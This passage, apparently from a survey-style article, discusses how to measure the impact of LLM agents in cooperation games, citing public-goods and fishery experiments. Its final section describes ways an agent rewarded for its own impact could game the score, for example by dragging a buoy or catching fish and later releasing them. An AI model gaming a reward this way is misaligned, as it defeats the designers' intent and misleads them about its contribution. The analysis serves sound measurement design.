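In some games, an agent that gives generously may help nobody. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in a game where six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool falls short of 120 units, all players lose their remaining savings with probability p. To reach 120 with equal contributions, each player needs to give 20 units, or 2 per round.

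When p is zero, the savings are safe whatever happens, so a contribution costs the giver and helps nobody. Four of the five models still gave between 18 and 37 units on average, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. These gifts would count as large positive impacts under a signed measure of the pool, but as zero under a measure of the other players' returns.

A low risk also makes the equal split a poor choice for the group. It leaves each player with 20 units for certain, but if nobody gives anything, each keeps an average of 40 · (1 − p), which is more whenever p is below ½. Most of the models gave about the same at every positive risk, which the researchers call a default. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an average of 18 units with neutral wording alone, but only 0.3 when an added instruction said that only the player's own cash mattered.

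Some models also kept giving after the result was certain. When playing with five scripted partners who always gave the maximum, Grok 4.20 gave another 16.2 units on average after the pool had reached its target. The prompt didn't show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain part of this.

### The last-round shortfall

Qwen3-235B made the opposite mistake. It usually gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. When a mixed group needed one more round of equal shares to reach the target, Qwen gave nothing in 92% of cases, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave nothing in 0.1%. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

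Huynh and colleagues calculated what would have happened if Qwen had given 2 units each time it gave zero in the last round. Of the 323 failed mixed groups that included Qwen, 92% would have succeeded. The calculation keeps every other recorded contribution fixed, and the researchers describe it as arithmetic, not as a tested intervention.

Holding the others fixed is reasonable within the last round, because all six players choose at the same time and no later moves follow. But a real remedy, such as a new prompt, might also change Qwen's earlier moves, and its partners could react to those. In the same experiments, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 20 units among copies of itself but only 10.5 beside five generous Grok agents. The 92% therefore estimates how much the missing payments mattered in these games, and Qwen with such a remedy might rescue more or fewer groups.

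The figure also combines all of Qwen's seats. Suppose three of the six players are Qwen agents, and everyone has paid an equal share for nine rounds. The pool then holds 108 units. If only the other three pay in the last round, it ends at 114. One more payment would raise it to 116, which is still too little, so each Qwen agent has a leave-one-out impact of zero on the group's success.

### Disposition, ability and opportunity

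An agent's effect on others depends on what it is inclined to do, what it is able to do, and what its situation allows. A fisher whose boat has sunk takes no fish and scores +8.3 against the fair share, the same as a fisher who stays home to protect the stock.

To check that their games were social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues changed what some agents could do. They created cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from picking apples where few remained, and free-riders in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean. An impact measure couldn't have distinguished this imposed behaviour from cooperation or selfishness that the agents had chosen.

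In GovSim, a group of four Mistral 7B agents depleted the shared resource even when all of them had cooperative roles, which suggests that they couldn't work out or keep to a sustainable harvest. An observer who saw only the empty resource might conclude that the agents were greedy.

Separating these explanations requires testing the same agent in many situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest built on this idea. The tasks included haggling, organising a strike and forming an alliance. In most scenarios everyone could gain, so an agent usually had an opportunity to cooperate. Each agent was sometimes in the majority and sometimes a newcomer among strangers. Some partners were uncooperative, to test whether an agent could adapt when cooperating didn't benefit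 it.

All 25 teams had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2, and could change only the code around it, so differences in score didn't come from a stronger model. Before the contest began, the researchers labelled the skills each scenario required. They then used the scores to estimate each agent's abilities. Persuasion was the main skill that set the best agents apart from a simple rational baseline. The worst agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

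An agent that tries to cooperate can thus score low in the contest because it persuades poorly. The scores also depend on Smith and colleagues' view of cooperation, because they decided beforehand which strategies counted as cooperative.

### Raising the score without helping

Rewarding an agent for its own impact adds another difficulty, because the agent can look for the easiest way to raise the score. EMuReL avoids this by using only the impact of fellow agents, but several methods for teams reward an agent's own impact.

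Suppose the pond's state includes a buoy's position in metres as well as the number of fish. A fisher who catches nothing but drags the buoy 40 metres has an unsigned impact of 40, more than the third fisher's 37.5. The fisher can drag it back next season and score another 40. A learned encoder of the kind EMuReL uses probably wouldn't ignore the buoy, because its inverse model is used to infer each agent's action, and the buoy's movement is good evidence of that.

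Measuring the effect on other fishers' returns gives the buoy a value of zero, but a reward that counts benefits and ignores harm can still be exploited. A fisher can take 10 fish one season and collect a reward for releasing them the next. Subtracting the harm removes most of the gain from doing this.

A fair-share baseline creates a different loophole, because it rewards people for fish they leave in the water. Someone who never meant to fish could register as a fourth fisher. The sustainable share would fall to 5, and the new fisher would score +6.25 in each season they didn't fish.
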